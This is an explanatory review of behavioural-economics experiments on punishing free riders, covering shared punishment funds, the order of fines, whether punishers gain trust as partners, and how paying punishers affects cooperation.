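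People who won't punish a non-punisher themselves might still vote for a rule that fines her. Voting for a fine costs the voter nothing at the time, singles nobody out and gives no particular person a reason for revenge. The reluctance to fine Clara personally in the Canadian experiments is therefore weak evidence that people would oppose a general rule that would fine her.

### Learning to prefer the fund

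A group can also end up with such a fund without voting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, had 238 first-year students in Vienna play 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. In every round, each student either stayed out or chose a game with no punishment, one with individual punishment or one with a fund. Students then played with the members of their group who had chosen the same game. The experimenters tripled each contribution and divided it among the other players, so a contributor got nothing back from her own money.

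Punishing a free rider individually cost half a unit and took one unit from that person. Paying into the fund also cost half a unit but took one unit from every offender. In nine groups the fund fined only free riders, and in the other nine it also fined non-payers. After each round, the students saw how much every strategy had earned and had 15 seconds to choose again.

| | Fund fines only free riders | Fund also fines non-payers |
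|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose individual punishment in round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose individual punishment in round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

Students in the two sets of groups began with similar preferences, so the later difference probably reflects what they experienced. Students who had chosen the fund paid into it in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions when it fined non-payers, and in 54 of 1,149 when it did not. When students switched strategies, about 71% of the time they moved to one that was earning more at that point.

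In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, students earned about the same on average with the fund (4.46 units per round) as with individual punishment (4.49), including the 3 units they received at the start of each round. The fund's advantage was that almost everyone shared the cost of enforcement. Under individual punishment, punishers averaged only 3.78 units, while students who contributed but left the punishing to others averaged 4.77. Students who paid into the fund averaged 4.49.

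When students chose individually, more of them accepted fines for non-payers in Vienna than in Kiel. One reason may be that when the students in Vienna were offered a fund that fined non-payers, they could not choose one that didn't. They also had 50 rounds to learn, whereas the students in Kiel had 15 and were still moving towards the stricter fund when the rounds ended.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out revenge, corrupt authorities and the punishment of cooperators. These omissions favored individual punishment, since revenge did much of the harm in the repeated group games. They also favored the fund, since real police forces sometimes fine the wrong person or keep the money.

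### Whom should a fund fine first?

The funds described so far could not run out of money. In Vienna, a single payment of half a unit took one unit from every offender, whether there was one or ten. Real authorities have limited budgets and must decide whom to punish first. Ozono and colleagues predicted that a fund would work better if it punished members who had not paid into it before it punished free riders, even though its purpose is to stop free riding.

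Their students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. The public goods game had the same numbers as the one in York. Each student also received 9 tokens for the fund and could pay in any number of them. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then from the next worst, until its money ran out. Students could avoid fines for free riding by contributing all 20 tokens, and fines for failing to pay by putting all 9 into the fund.

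In the first experiment, with 172 students, each token paid into the fund took one token from an offender. The table compares the four rules over rounds 8 to 14, when students' behavior had had time to stabilize. A rule marked "high" had a significantly higher value than every rule marked "low" in the same column.

| Rule | Payments into the fund | Contributions to the common pot |
|---|---|---|
| Fine free riders only | Low | Low |
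| Fine free riders first, then non-payers | Low | Low |
| Fine non-payers only | High | Low |
| Fine non-payers first, then free riders | High | High |

Threatening members who did not pay into the punishment fund with whatever punishment was left over worked no better than not threatening them. Fining only these members filled the fund but gave nobody a reason to contribute to the common pot.

### How fines turn a dilemma into a coordination game

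A simpler game that Ozono and colleagues describe helps to explain these results. Four members have 1 token each, and the fund fines only non-payers. A member who pays in gives up her token and ends with 0. Suppose that s of the other three pay and that each token in the fund takes R tokens from offenders. The fund then takes R × s tokens from the 4 − s non-payers. If they share the loss equally, each non-payer ends with

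1 − R × s ÷ (4 − s)

A negative result means that she also loses some of her other earnings.

| Other members who pay | Payer ends with | Non-payer ends with, R = 1 | Non-payer ends with, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −8 |

Paying is better than not paying if the result for a non-payer is below 0, which happens when

s > 4 ÷ (R + 1)

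With R = 1, paying is worthwhile for a member only if all three of the others pay, while with R = 3, two are enough. The game has two equilibria, because nobody gains by stopping if everybody pays, or by starting if nobody pays. It is a coordination game, in which each member wants to do what she expects the others to do.

A fund that fines only free riders gives members no such incentive to pay in. A member who contributes fully to the public good avoids the fines whether or not she pays into the fund, so if she cares only about her earnings in that round, she won't pay in, whatever the others do.

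The ratio also affects how confident members need to be that others will pay. Suppose a member thinks that each of the others will pay with the same probability, independently. On average over the rows of the table, she does better by paying if that probability is above about 54% when R = 1, or above about 25% when R = 3. Paying is also safer. She ends with 0 whatever happens if she pays, but may gain 1 token or lose several if she doesn't. Ozono and colleagues note that people in earlier coordination experiments tended to avoid risk, which would favour the equilibrium in which everybody pays.

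### Why the order matters only when money is short

The full game adds free riders, so the fund's fines may go to them instead of to non-payers. Suppose David again contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, leaving him with 44 tokens and them with 24 each. Anna, Ben and David each pay 9 tokens into the fund. Clara can also pay 9 and finish with 24, or keep the 9 tokens and have 33 before any fines.

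If Clara does not pay into the fund, it receives 27 tokens and, at a ratio of 1, can take 27 tokens from members. If the fund fines free riders first, it takes all 27 from David, and Clara keeps her 33. If it fines non-payers first, it takes all 27 from Clara and leaves her with 6.

With a ratio of 3, the same payments let the fund take 81 tokens. David and Clara have only 77 between them, so the fund can take everything from both, whichever comes first.

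| Clara's tokens at the end of the round | She pays | She doesn't pay, ratio 1 | She doesn't pay, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders first | 24 | 33 | 0 |
| Non-payers first | 24 | 6 | 0 |

Because the fund fines non-payers first, David escapes punishment in the round when Clara refuses to pay. Once Clara expects the fine, she pays, and the fund can spend all 36 tokens on punishing David. That leaves him with 8 tokens, compared with the 32 he would have had by contributing.

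A second experiment, with 116 students and a ratio of 3, confirmed that the order no longer made a significant difference, although contributions were so high under both orders that there was little room for one. The rule that had failed at a ratio of 1 clearly worked here. Under both orders, students contributed more and paid more into the fund than when it fined only free riders. With free riders first, every group contributed fully from the fourth round onwards.

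The higher ratio also helped in groups whose fund fined free riders first, according to the working-paper version, *Does the order of punishment matter?* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017). With a ratio of 3, these groups already contributed more in the first round, probably because students expected free riding to be expensive. The fund then had fewer free riders to fine and more money left to fine members who had not paid into it. Payments into the fund rose from the first round to the second, whereas with a ratio of 1 they seemed to fall, though that drop was not quite significant.

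Even with a high ratio, a fund may run out of money before it reaches any non-payers if free riding is widespread or members have little to pay in. The order of punishment will then matter again.

These results also weaken the doubt that shared funds work only when players can stay out of the game, as they could in the other three experiments. In the model that Traulsen's and Zhang's teams set out to test, free riders take over when everyone has to take part. Ozono's students had to take part, yet most of their groups cooperated well when the fund could punish members who did not pay into it.

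### The cost of paying when nobody cheats

At a ratio of 1, the groups that fined non-payers first contributed the most but didn't earn significantly more than groups under any other rule. Comparing four extreme cases shows that the payments themselves explain much of this.

| What all four members do | Tokens each member ends with |
|---|---|
| Contribute everything, pay nothing into the fund | 41 |
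| Contribute everything, pay everything into the fund | 32 |
| Contribute nothing, pay nothing into the fund | 29 |
| Contribute nothing, pay everything into the fund | 20 |

Cooperation is worth 12 tokens to each member, but a fully financed fund costs each member 9 of those tokens even if it never fines anyone. Students kept paying into the fund after everyone had begun to contribute, because the rule punished those who stopped paying. A higher ratio doesn't reduce this cost, and earnings didn't differ significantly between the rules in the second experiment either.

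As the last row shows, when a fund fines only non-payers, members can pay in to avoid being fined while free riding continues, which leaves everyone worse off than with no fund. Groups under this rule earned significantly less than groups whose fund fined only free riders or fined them before non-payers.

When all four members pay and nobody commits an offence, 36 tokens are left in the fund. Nobody received this surplus in the experiments, but a ruler who controlled such a fund could keep it. With a ratio of 1, the surplus was larger under the two rules that fined non-payers first, and it was about the same whether or not the fund also fined free riders. A selfish ruler would therefore have good reason to punish people who withheld their taxes but little reason to care whether they cooperated with one another, which Ozono and colleagues call a risk of tyranny.

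*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which a leader controlled the punishment fund. Groups of five followers played a public goods game, and each follower then decided whether to give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could spend the tokens on punishing anyone, with each token spent taking two from the person punished, and kept the rest. The leader's budget came from the followers in 27 groups and from the experimenters in 18.

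Leaders who depended on their followers for money punished free riders more heavily. Average contributions were not significantly higher in their groups, but eight of these 27 groups contributed more than 80% of what they could, compared with none of the 18 groups whose leaders did not depend on followers. Followers contributed and earned the most under the ten leaders who punished both free riders and non-payers. The five leaders who punished only non-payers ended up an average of 42.8 tokens ahead of their followers, compared with 5.2 for leaders who punished both, and their profits were not significantly lower than those of leaders who punished both. With so few leaders, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in profit, but it does not show that greed alone will lead a ruler to punish free riders.

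Zhang and colleagues mention returning part of the unused money to those who paid it in. In Ozono's four-player game, a full refund would raise each member's earnings from 32 to 41 tokens if everyone complied, while non-payers would still risk a fine. Refunds would suit a fund that follows an automatic rule, but a human leader might lose interest in enforcement, since leaders whose income didn't depend on their followers punished less.

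## Whether people trust and choose punishers as partners

People who punish at their own expense might recover the cost without any fund or rule, if others then prefer to deal with them. Someone who has watched Anna punish David may entrust her with more money than they would Clara, or pick her for the next project. Choosing a trustworthy partner benefits the observer, unlike fining Clara or rewarding Anna, so the observer needs no further incentive.

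In many experiments, people trust punishers more than they trust those who did nothing, most clearly when the punisher was an observer defending someone else. But they usually prefer a person who helped the victim, and the extra trust is often worth less than what the punisher paid to punish.

### Trust after five rounds of free riding

The doctoral research described earlier found that Canadian students trusted punishers more than non-punishers after five rounds of a public goods game, but not after one. They played in groups of four with a punishment ratio of 3 and 10 lab dollars a round, worth one Canadian dollar in all. *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment* (Barclay, 2006) reported four studies on the subject.

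In the first study, 52 students played five rounds against computer players they believed were people. One of these players was a persistent free rider. The students then rated imaginary people who did or didn't punish free riders. They considered the punishers more trustworthy, more concerned with the group and more worthy of respect, but no nicer.

In the next two studies, students played the public goods game and then decided how much of 10 lab dollars to send to each of the other players in a trust game. The computer-controlled punisher and non-punisher had contributed the same total, so they differed only in how they treated the free rider.

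| Students who sent | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| More to the punisher | 4 | 9 |
| The same to both | 15 | 16 |
| More to the non-punisher | 3 | 2 |

Most students treated the two players alike even after five rounds. The average difference in the punisher's favour was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it came from students who had punished more than most. Because so few students distinguished between the players, the difference between the one-round and five-round results could also be due to chance, although Barclay again found no effect in an unpublished repeat of the one-round study.

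In the five-round game, the punisher waited a round before acting, punished only the free rider and stopped soon after the free rider began to contribute. Even so, students spent no more on fining the non-punisher than on fining the punisher. When the experimenter told them that one of the other players had sent them money, they returned an average of 10.3 lab dollars out of 24 to the punisher and 12.9 to the non-punisher, a difference that could be due to chance. Although students trusted the punisher a little more, they did not reward her for punishing.

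The fourth study used 15 groups of real players. Barclay called punishment justified if the punisher had contributed more than the target and either punished the lowest contributor or started there and worked upwards. Of the 113 punishments, 49 were unjustified, and most of those were retaliation. Players entrusted more money to group members who had given more justified punishment, and unjustified punishment reduced trust about as much as justified punishment increased it. When Barclay left out the lowest contributor in each group, who could hardly count as a justified punisher, the advantage of justified punishers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

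### Punishing as a sign of trustworthiness

Barclay's punishers had a stake in the game, but in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether uninvolved observers who punish also gain trust. Online participants played in two stages. In the first, one person decided whether to share money with another, and an observer could pay to punish a refusal. In the second, a newcomer who knew what the observer had done decided how much to send the observer in a trust game. Among 397 pairs, newcomers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers. Punishers were also more trustworthy, returning 8 percentage points more of what they received.

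Jordan and colleagues explain this as costly signalling, in which an action reveals a hidden quality because it is more worthwhile for people who have that quality. Jordan (2016), in *Evolution of moral outrage*, gives the example of two summer interns. Ted hopes for a career at the company, so he benefits from working hard when a colleague trusts him with a project. He also benefits from criticising a co-worker for slacking, because the boss may reward him for it. Eric only wants a line on his CV and has little reason to do either. A colleague who hears Ted criticise the slacker can therefore infer that Ted would probably work hard if trusted with a project.

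Some numbers show how the inference works. Suppose half of all possible partners are trustworthy. A trustworthy partner earns the chooser 5 points and an exploitative one costs her 10, so picking at random loses her 2.5 points on average. If punishing is worthwhile for 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people, four out of five punishers are trustworthy, and picking a punisher earns her

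0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points

on average. Only two out of five non-punishers are trustworthy, so she should turn them down.

The answer changes if the chooser knows that the candidates could also have helped somebody directly. Suppose that helping is worthwhile for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people, regardless of whether punishing is. Then 8% of trustworthy people (0.4 × 0.2) and 9% of exploitative people (0.1 × 0.9) will punish without helping. Not helping is stronger evidence that someone is exploitative than punishing is that they are trustworthy, so fewer than half of these punishers are trustworthy, and picking one loses the chooser almost 3 points on average.

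Jordan and colleagues tested this by letting some observers play twice, once with the chance to punish and once with the chance to share money. The table compares them with observers who had only one of these chances.

| | Only this action possible | Both actions possible |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra share of money sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points |
| Extra share returned by punishers | 8 points | None |
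| People who helped | 81% | 82% |
| Extra share of money sent to helpers | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra share returned by helpers | 25 points | 22 points |

When people could both help and punish, helping kept nearly all its value but punishing lost most of it. Jordan and colleagues think this explains some of the conflicting results in earlier research. For example, the students in Barclay's experiment had already seen both the punisher and the non-punisher contribute generously, so the punishment added little.

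People might also send punishers money out of fear. To test this, Jordan and colleagues replaced the trust game for some participants with an ultimatum game, in which the receiver can pay to reject a low offer. This gives participants a reason to offer more to someone who is likely to retaliate. They offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 in a repeat of the trust game, so fear may explain a small part of the difference in the trust game.

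### When the other candidate helped the victim

In *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) compared punishers with people who compensated the victim. They ran 24 studies with 21,296 people, most of whom judged imaginary games with no real money at stake. In the basic game, one person takes 50 cents from another. An observer can then spend 10 cents either to take 50 cents from the taker or to give 50 cents to the victim.

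Participants judged the helper to be more moral and trustworthy than the punisher. Even participants who said they would have punished in the observer's place rated the helper higher, though by a smaller margin. The punisher's average rating was still above the middle of the scale. Participants also rated the helper higher when the imaginary sums were multiplied by 10,000, so that the taker took $5,000. People also chose helpers over punishers as partners.

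In another study, Dhaliwal and colleagues described the observer's character and asked what such a person would do. Among participants who read that the observer was trustworthy and moral, 76% expected the observer to help the victim, while 93% of those who read the opposite expected punishment. Participants did not have the option of answering that the observer would do nothing, which may have been the most natural guess for a bad person.

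Punishing harder didn't improve a punisher's reputation. Participants rated an observer who took 100 cents from the taker about the same as one who took 50. The first 50 cents had already cancelled the taker's profit, so the other 50 may have looked excessive.

In *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that spending more did raise trust when the punishment stayed within that limit. They had 103 students in Shanghai read about someone who kept 8 yuan out of 10 and gave 2 to another person. An observer with 10 yuan of his own could punish or keep his money in one scenario, and help or keep his money in another. The students rated the observer from 1 to 7.

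| Observer spent | Niceness, could punish | Niceness, could help | Trustworthiness, could punish | Trustworthiness, could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 yuan | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 yuan | 2.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Punishers and helpers who spent the same amount seemed equally trustworthy, but the more punishers spent, the less nice they seemed. It was only on average that punishing and helping brought the same reputation when an observer had just one of the two options, as Li and colleagues concluded. Helpers clearly outscored punishers at 5 yuan, but students offset this by scoring someone who declined to punish more highly overall than someone who declined to help. In a second group of students, who judged observers free to choose either response, helpers had the better reputation.

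Li and colleagues recount that in Raihani and Bshary's 2015 experiments, people gave more money to observers who had punished than to those who hadn't intervened, and even more to observers who had helped the victim.

Helping a victim leaves less doubt about the motive than punishing does. In Ethical Systems' *What Leaders Signal to Workers When They Compensate Victims*, one of the researchers behind the 24 studies explains that people have prominent incentives to punish besides wanting to help. A punisher may, for example, be angry or want to look tough. This suspicion has some basis, since Dhaliwal and colleagues found that people who chose to punish scored higher on tests of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy than people who chose to help. People admire compensating Ben more than punishing David, but compensation lets David keep everything he took and so gives him less reason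 to stop.

### Victims who punish, and punishers in groups

People give punishers less credit for defending themselves than for defending others. Gordon, Madden and Lea (2014), in *Both Loved and Feared*, showed 414 British students one of four news stories about a man. Students liked him best when he had stopped the mugging of an old man. When he had defended himself against a mugger, they liked him no more than when he had merely watched a flash mob. Only male students answered questions about dominance, and they considered him equally dominant in both fights.

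By stopping a mugging, John helped the victim as well as punishing the mugger, so the story probably overstates how much credit punishment alone earns. In a later study by Gordon and colleagues, participants thought that only a dominant person could intervene successfully and that a subordinate would be more likely to face retaliation. The people who most need a better reputation may therefore be the least able to gain one by punishing.

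In *Why we don't always punish*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) had 200 people choose partners for a trust game. The candidates had supposedly played an earlier game in which someone proposes an unfair split of a dollar. Some had responded as the victim and others as an observer acting for the victim. Candidates could accept the split, divide the dollar equally or raise the victim's share to match the proposer's. They could also punish the proposer by cutting the proposer's share, reversing the split or leaving both players with nothing. Participants knew each candidate's favourite response and chose between two candidates at a time.

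Victims who accepted unfair splits won 73% of these comparisons, but observers who accepted them on someone else's behalf won only 45%. Participants also chose punitive observers much more often than punitive victims. Martin and colleagues likewise found leniency towards passive victims. Candidates who raised the victim's share without punishing anyone were the most popular in both roles, winning 80% of comparisons as victims and 82% as observers.

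These candidates had sacrificed nothing, because the experimenter supplied the extra money and a victim who "compensated" took more for himself. Participants may have liked the response because it left nobody worse off, whereas someone has to pay for real compensation.

The difference between victims and observers doesn't explain all the results. In the first study in Li and Mifune (2023), *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, 240 students in Japan read about an imaginary public goods game with one free rider and three contributors, one of whom punished the free rider. The students rated the punisher well below the other two contributors and were less willing to help the punisher with everyday problems. Participants also rated punishers poorly in Kiyonari and Barclay's direct comparison.

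In the second study, with 602 people, the punisher was always an outsider who had lost nothing. Participants still rated her slightly lower than an outsider who didn't punish when the free rider belonged to a group of four, but slightly higher when he had cheated a single partner. It made no significant difference whether the free rider had acted before the others, and so might have been protecting himself, or after they had cooperated. A 2020 experiment by Mifune and colleagues, cited by Li and Mifune, also found no difference between group members and outsiders as punishers. People's less favorable view of punishers in public goods games therefore can't be simply a reaction to victims taking revenge.

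Li and Mifune suggest that it may matter whether the offence takes place in a group or between two people. Their scenarios also differed in how much harm the free rider did. In the group, each contributor put in 1,000 yen and got 1,500 back, so they still made a profit, while the free rider ended up with 2,500. In the pair, the cooperator gave away 500 yen and got nothing back, which left her with only her 500-yen fee while her partner had 2,000. The punisher took 1,500 yen from the offender in both games. This left the free rider in the group with 500 yen less than the contributors, but the partner in the pair with the same amount as the cooperator. Participants may have objected to an excessive penalty for a minor offence rather than to punishment within groups.

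### Trusting a punisher without wanting to give her anything

People may look for different qualities in a partner depending on whether they need the partner to honour a bargain or hope for a gift. Heffner and FeldmanHall also had participants choose partners for a dictator game, in which the partner decides how to divide some money and the participant has to accept the division. Observers who had cut the proposer's share were chosen less often for this game than for the trust game. Participants seem to have expected these observers to be more likely to return a favour than to be generous.

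Horita's 2010 study also distinguished between partners who would provide money and partners who would receive it. According to Li and Mifune, people were more likely to choose punishers as providers and less likely to choose them as receivers. Li and colleagues describe a similar reluctance in a 2012 study by Ozono and Watabe, in which people dividing money gave less to the punisher and more to a candidate who had done something kind. In all of this work, people respond most positively to punishers when they themselves stand to gain from a punisher's fairness.

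That fits the signalling explanation better than one based on gratitude. If people were grateful to punishers for protecting the group, they would gladly give them money. Raihani and Bshary's experiments are an exception, because people did give money to observers who had punished, though helpers received more there too.

Li and Mifune averaged ratings of trustworthiness, likability and kindness, which could hide differences between them. Barclay measured trustworthiness and niceness separately and found that punishers were rated as more trustworthy but not nicer. The table groups the main comparisons by who the punisher was compared with.

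| Study | Punisher | Alternative | Measure | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclay, five rounds | Group member | Did nothing | Money entrusted | Punisher, slightly |
| Barclay, five rounds | Group member | Did nothing | Niceness | Neither |
| Li and Mifune | Outsider judging a group | Did nothing | Combined rating | Non-punisher |
| Li and Mifune | Outsider judging a pair | Did nothing | Combined rating | Punisher |
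| Jordan and colleagues | Observer | Did nothing | Money entrusted | Punisher |
| Heffner and FeldmanHall | Victim | Accepted the unfair split | Partner for a trust game | Person who accepted |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues | Observer | Helped the victim | Character, partner choice | Helper |

### Competing for a place in the next game

If punishing makes someone a more attractive partner, people should punish more when they have to compete for partners. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested this online with 902 observers. Each had 50 cents and could spend up to 45 in response to an unfair division of money. Half could only punish the person responsible, who lost one cent for each cent spent, and half could only help the victim, who gained one cent for each cent spent.

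The experimenters then paired the observers, and one of each pair played a trust game with a newcomer. In the first version, chance decided which observer played, and the newcomer didn't know what either had done. In the second, chance still decided, but the newcomer knew what they had done. In the third, the newcomer knew this and chose between them. If observers spent more in the third version than in the second, that would suggest they were competing to be chosen.

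Observers spent about 5 cents more when the newcomer would know what they had done, and 8 cents more when she would also pick between them. The 3-cent difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). These figures combine punishing and helping. When the newcomer would pick, the increase was about 4 cents smaller for punishing than for helping, but that difference was only just significant.

| | Could punish | Could help |
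|---|---|---|
| Average amount spent | 9 cents | 16 cents |
| Observers who spent nothing | 58% | 29% |
| Newcomers who picked the bigger spender | 36 of 56 | 63 of 65 |

Newcomers who had a choice preferred the heavier punisher, but their preference for the bigger helper was nearly unanimous. This difference made sense, because observers who spent nothing on helping returned less in the trust game than observers who spent nothing on punishing.

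People didn't compete by helping either, so the lack of competition isn't specific to punishment. They had competed by helping in earlier experiments, but Batistoni and colleagues point out that the winners in those experiments gained direct access to new money, whereas the newcomer in theirs was free to send nothing. The game may also have confused many participants, since half of the newcomers answered at least one question about the rules incorrectly. People showed no sign of trying to outdo one another in punishing, but they might have done so for a more valuable prize.

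Batistoni and colleagues cite a finding by Dhaliwal and colleagues that people sometimes prefer a punisher to a helper as a leader when the role calls for toughness. Candidates might punish more to get such a role, but this is an open question.

### Whether the extra trust covers the cost

A place in the trust game was worth roughly 36 cents to an observer, based on figures from Batistoni and colleagues. Newcomers sent 18 cents on average, which tripled to 54, and the observer returned a third. The heavier punisher in a pair got the place 64% of the time and the lighter one 36%, a difference of about 29 percentage points, worth roughly 10 cents. For helpers, the difference was 94 points, worth about 34 cents. Outspending a rival on punishment was therefore profitable only if it cost less than about 10 cents, which is close to the 9 cents that observers spent on average.

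An observer who was sure of a place gained less. For every 10 cents more that an observer had spent, newcomers sent about 3 cents more, which became 9 after tripling. Even an observer who returned nothing would therefore have lost a little money. Among participants who understood the game, newcomers sent about 4 cents more, which became 13 after tripling. An observer who returned the usual third would have kept less than 9 cents for every 10 spent.

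Barclay's results were somewhat more favourable. In his fourth study, people who gave more justified punishment had not earned significantly less than others in their group by the end of the trust game, and he concluded that the extra trust had apparently made up for the cost of punishing. But the study had only 60 players, so it could have missed a real loss.

A single trust game is also unlikely to repay the full cost of punishing. If it more than covered that cost, a cheat could punish a free rider, attract a large sum and keep it all. People would then learn to discount punishment as a sign of trustworthiness until cheats no longer profited from it. Barclay argues that punishers can recover the full cost only in longer relationships, where an honest punisher keeps earning from her partner's trust while a cheat loses it after the first betrayal.

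How long the relationship must last depends on the size of the effect. If n is the number of later games, s the share of partners who know what the punisher did, g her gain from each game with such a partner and c the cost of punishing, she comes out ahead when

n × s × g > c

Suppose Anna spends 4 points on punishing David and then plays trust games in which each partner has 10 points to send. If partners send 5 points to non-punishers, they would send Anna 6.6, based on the effect that Jordan and colleagues measured. If non-punishers return 30% of the tripled amount and Anna returns 38%, she keeps about 12.3 points per game, 1.8 more than the 10.5 a non-punisher keeps. She needs three such games to recover her 4 points if every partner knows that she punished David, and five if only half of them know. If her partners also know whether she helped anyone when she had the chance, they send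 her only 0.4 points more than a non-punisher. She would then need five games even if every partner knew about the punishment and she returned only 30%, as non-punishers do.

Such a small advantage could easily make up for what punishers lose by punishing in a workplace or a village, where people deal with one another hundreds of times, but probably not in a market of strangers. These estimates also leave out revenge, which wiped out much of what punishers gained in some of the repeated group games.

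People can usually gain a better reputation by helping than by punishing, and they seem to know it. Li and colleagues found that students who could either punish or help preferred to punish when nobody would find out, but to help when others would. So publicity may make people less likely to punish when they can help instead, even though it raises the reward for punishing when they have no other way to respond.

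Punishing someone where others can see it can also improve the punisher's reputation even when the punishment isn't needed. Jordan notes that a person may gain from punishing someone whom others have already punished, or someone who made an honest mistake. In the opening example, an onlooker might trust Clara more if she punished David too, even though Anna and Ben had already punished him enough.

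## What happens when punishers are paid

Punishers often gain less from later partners' trust than they spend on punishing, and a group could pay them the difference. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested such payments in a series of experiments in the United States. Observers punished selfish players more often when they received a bonus for it, but the players at risk of punishment shared less when the observer was paid.

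### A bonus for every punishment

In the game, David has $20 and must either keep all of it or give Ben half. Anna, an observer who has lost nothing, then decides whether to take a fixed sum from David, either $5 or $10 depending on the condition. Nobody receives the money she takes. She can take it whether or not David shared, and in the paid conditions she earns a bonus whenever she does. David knows about the bonus but not its size. The instructions avoided words such as "punish", so players had to work out for themselves what Anna's power was for.

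In the first experiment, 950 people made David's decision once. Ben gets $10 if David shares and nothing otherwise, so we can calculate how many people shared from the average earnings that Alam and Rai report for receivers. With no observer, 58% shared, compared with 59% with an unpaid observer and 49% with a paid one. The drop with paid observers was significant (p = 0.03), while unpaid observers made no difference. The size of the penalty, $5 or $10, had no detectable effect. A further experiment produced the same basic result in a public goods game.

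The second experiment had 668 people across all three roles, who played 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice in a row. The first four rounds had no observers, and sharing declined. Four rounds with paid observers and four with unpaid ones followed, in either order. Sharing held steady with unpaid observers but fell with paid ones, although the bonus was only 5 cents. The table shows how often observers punished.

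| What the player did | Unpaid observers punished | Paid observers punished |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the money | 51% | 72% |
| Shared equally | 8% | 23% |

Sharing fell in the very first round with paid observers, before any of them had punished anyone.

In an earlier experiment, *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (Rai, 2022) found that a bonus cut people's willingness to punish unfair offers nearly in half, and that payments restored it only if they were large enough. People thought worse of punishers who took money, so observers may have turned down the bonus to avoid looking mercenary. Telling them that paid punishment still signalled virtue also restored their willingness. It is unclear why a 5-cent bonus had the opposite effect three years later.

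### The incentive to share grew while sharing fell

Paid observers punished fair players more often, but their punishment of selfish players rose more in absolute terms. The next table applies these rates to a $10 penalty. The results are approximate because the rates combine rounds with $5 and $10 penalties.

| With a $10 penalty | Unpaid observer | Paid observer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss after keeping $20 | $5.10 | $7.20 |
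| Expected loss after sharing | $0.80 | $2.30 |
| Extra loss from keeping | $4.30 | $4.90 |
| Average left after keeping | $14.90 | $12.80 |
| Average left after sharing | $9.20 | $7.70 |

Payment therefore made sharing 60 cents more attractive relative to keeping. If players had responded only to the money, sharing should have risen slightly or stayed the same.

Keeping the money was still more profitable, by $5.70 with an unpaid observer and $5.10 with a paid one. If F is the penalty, and k and s are the chances of punishment after keeping and sharing, then

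gain from keeping = 10 − F × (k − s)

With a $10 penalty, the expected gain from selfishness can't fall below zero, even if the observer punishes every selfish player and no fair one. Anyone who shared must have had a reason other than money, such as a sense of fairness. The experiments show that payment can weaken such reasons, but not what happens when the penalty is large enough to make selfishness unprofitable. At these punishment rates, the penalty would have to be more than $23 with unpaid observers but only a little over $20 with paid ones, so bounties might look better where fines are heavy.

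### Hidden motives or fear of unfair punishment

Alam and Rai argue that payment hides the punisher's motive. If Anna punishes selfish players without pay, David can infer that she objects to selfishness, that she will probably leave him alone if he shares, and that sharing is the accepted thing to do. If she earns a bonus for punishing, she may be doing it only for the money, so David can no longer be confident of any of this.

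Paying observers makes punishment a less reliable sign that the punished person was selfish. Suppose half of all players share, and an onlooker sees an observer punish someone without knowing what that person did. Based on the punishment rates, the chance that the person was selfish is 86% if the observer is unpaid (51 ÷ (51 + 8)) and 76% if she is paid (72 ÷ (72 + 23)). The loss of information was greater in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013). People who knew that enforcers could profit from punishing no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment lost much of its influence on behaviour.

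A simpler explanation is that David fears losing money after sharing. If Anna takes $10 from him after he shares, he ends up with nothing, and paying her nearly triples the risk that she will. Alam and Rai's account already includes this fear, so the open question is whether payment does further damage by making it less clear that people ought to share.

Fear of losing money in general can't explain the drop, because payment made keeping riskier too. But people may resent a penalty for sharing more than the same penalty for keeping. Payment made sharing 60 cents more attractive and raised the risk of unfair punishment by 15 percentage points. If the extra resentment is worth h dollars to David, payment makes him less inclined to share when

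0.15 × h > 0.60

or when h is more than $4. Someone who gives away $10 and then loses the other $10 could easily feel that strongly about it. The early timing of the drop doesn't rule out this explanation either, since players could guess that an observer with a bonus would take money from everyone.

The third experiment tested whether fear would fade over eight rounds. A computer program played the observer for 994 people in David's position, taking $10 from them whenever they kept the money and nothing when they shared. They ended every round with $10 either way, so sharing cost them nothing. Sharing rose over the rounds with both supposedly paid and supposedly unpaid observers, but there was no sign that the gap between the two narrowed.

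Alam and Rai conclude that consistent punishment is a poor way to repair the damage. That seems right, but the lasting gap is weak evidence against fear as an explanation. Players had to share to learn that sharing was safe. Someone who kept the money in all eight rounds saw the observer punish every time, as would also have happened with an observer who punished everyone for the bonus. Showing players how the observer had treated other people would have been a better test.

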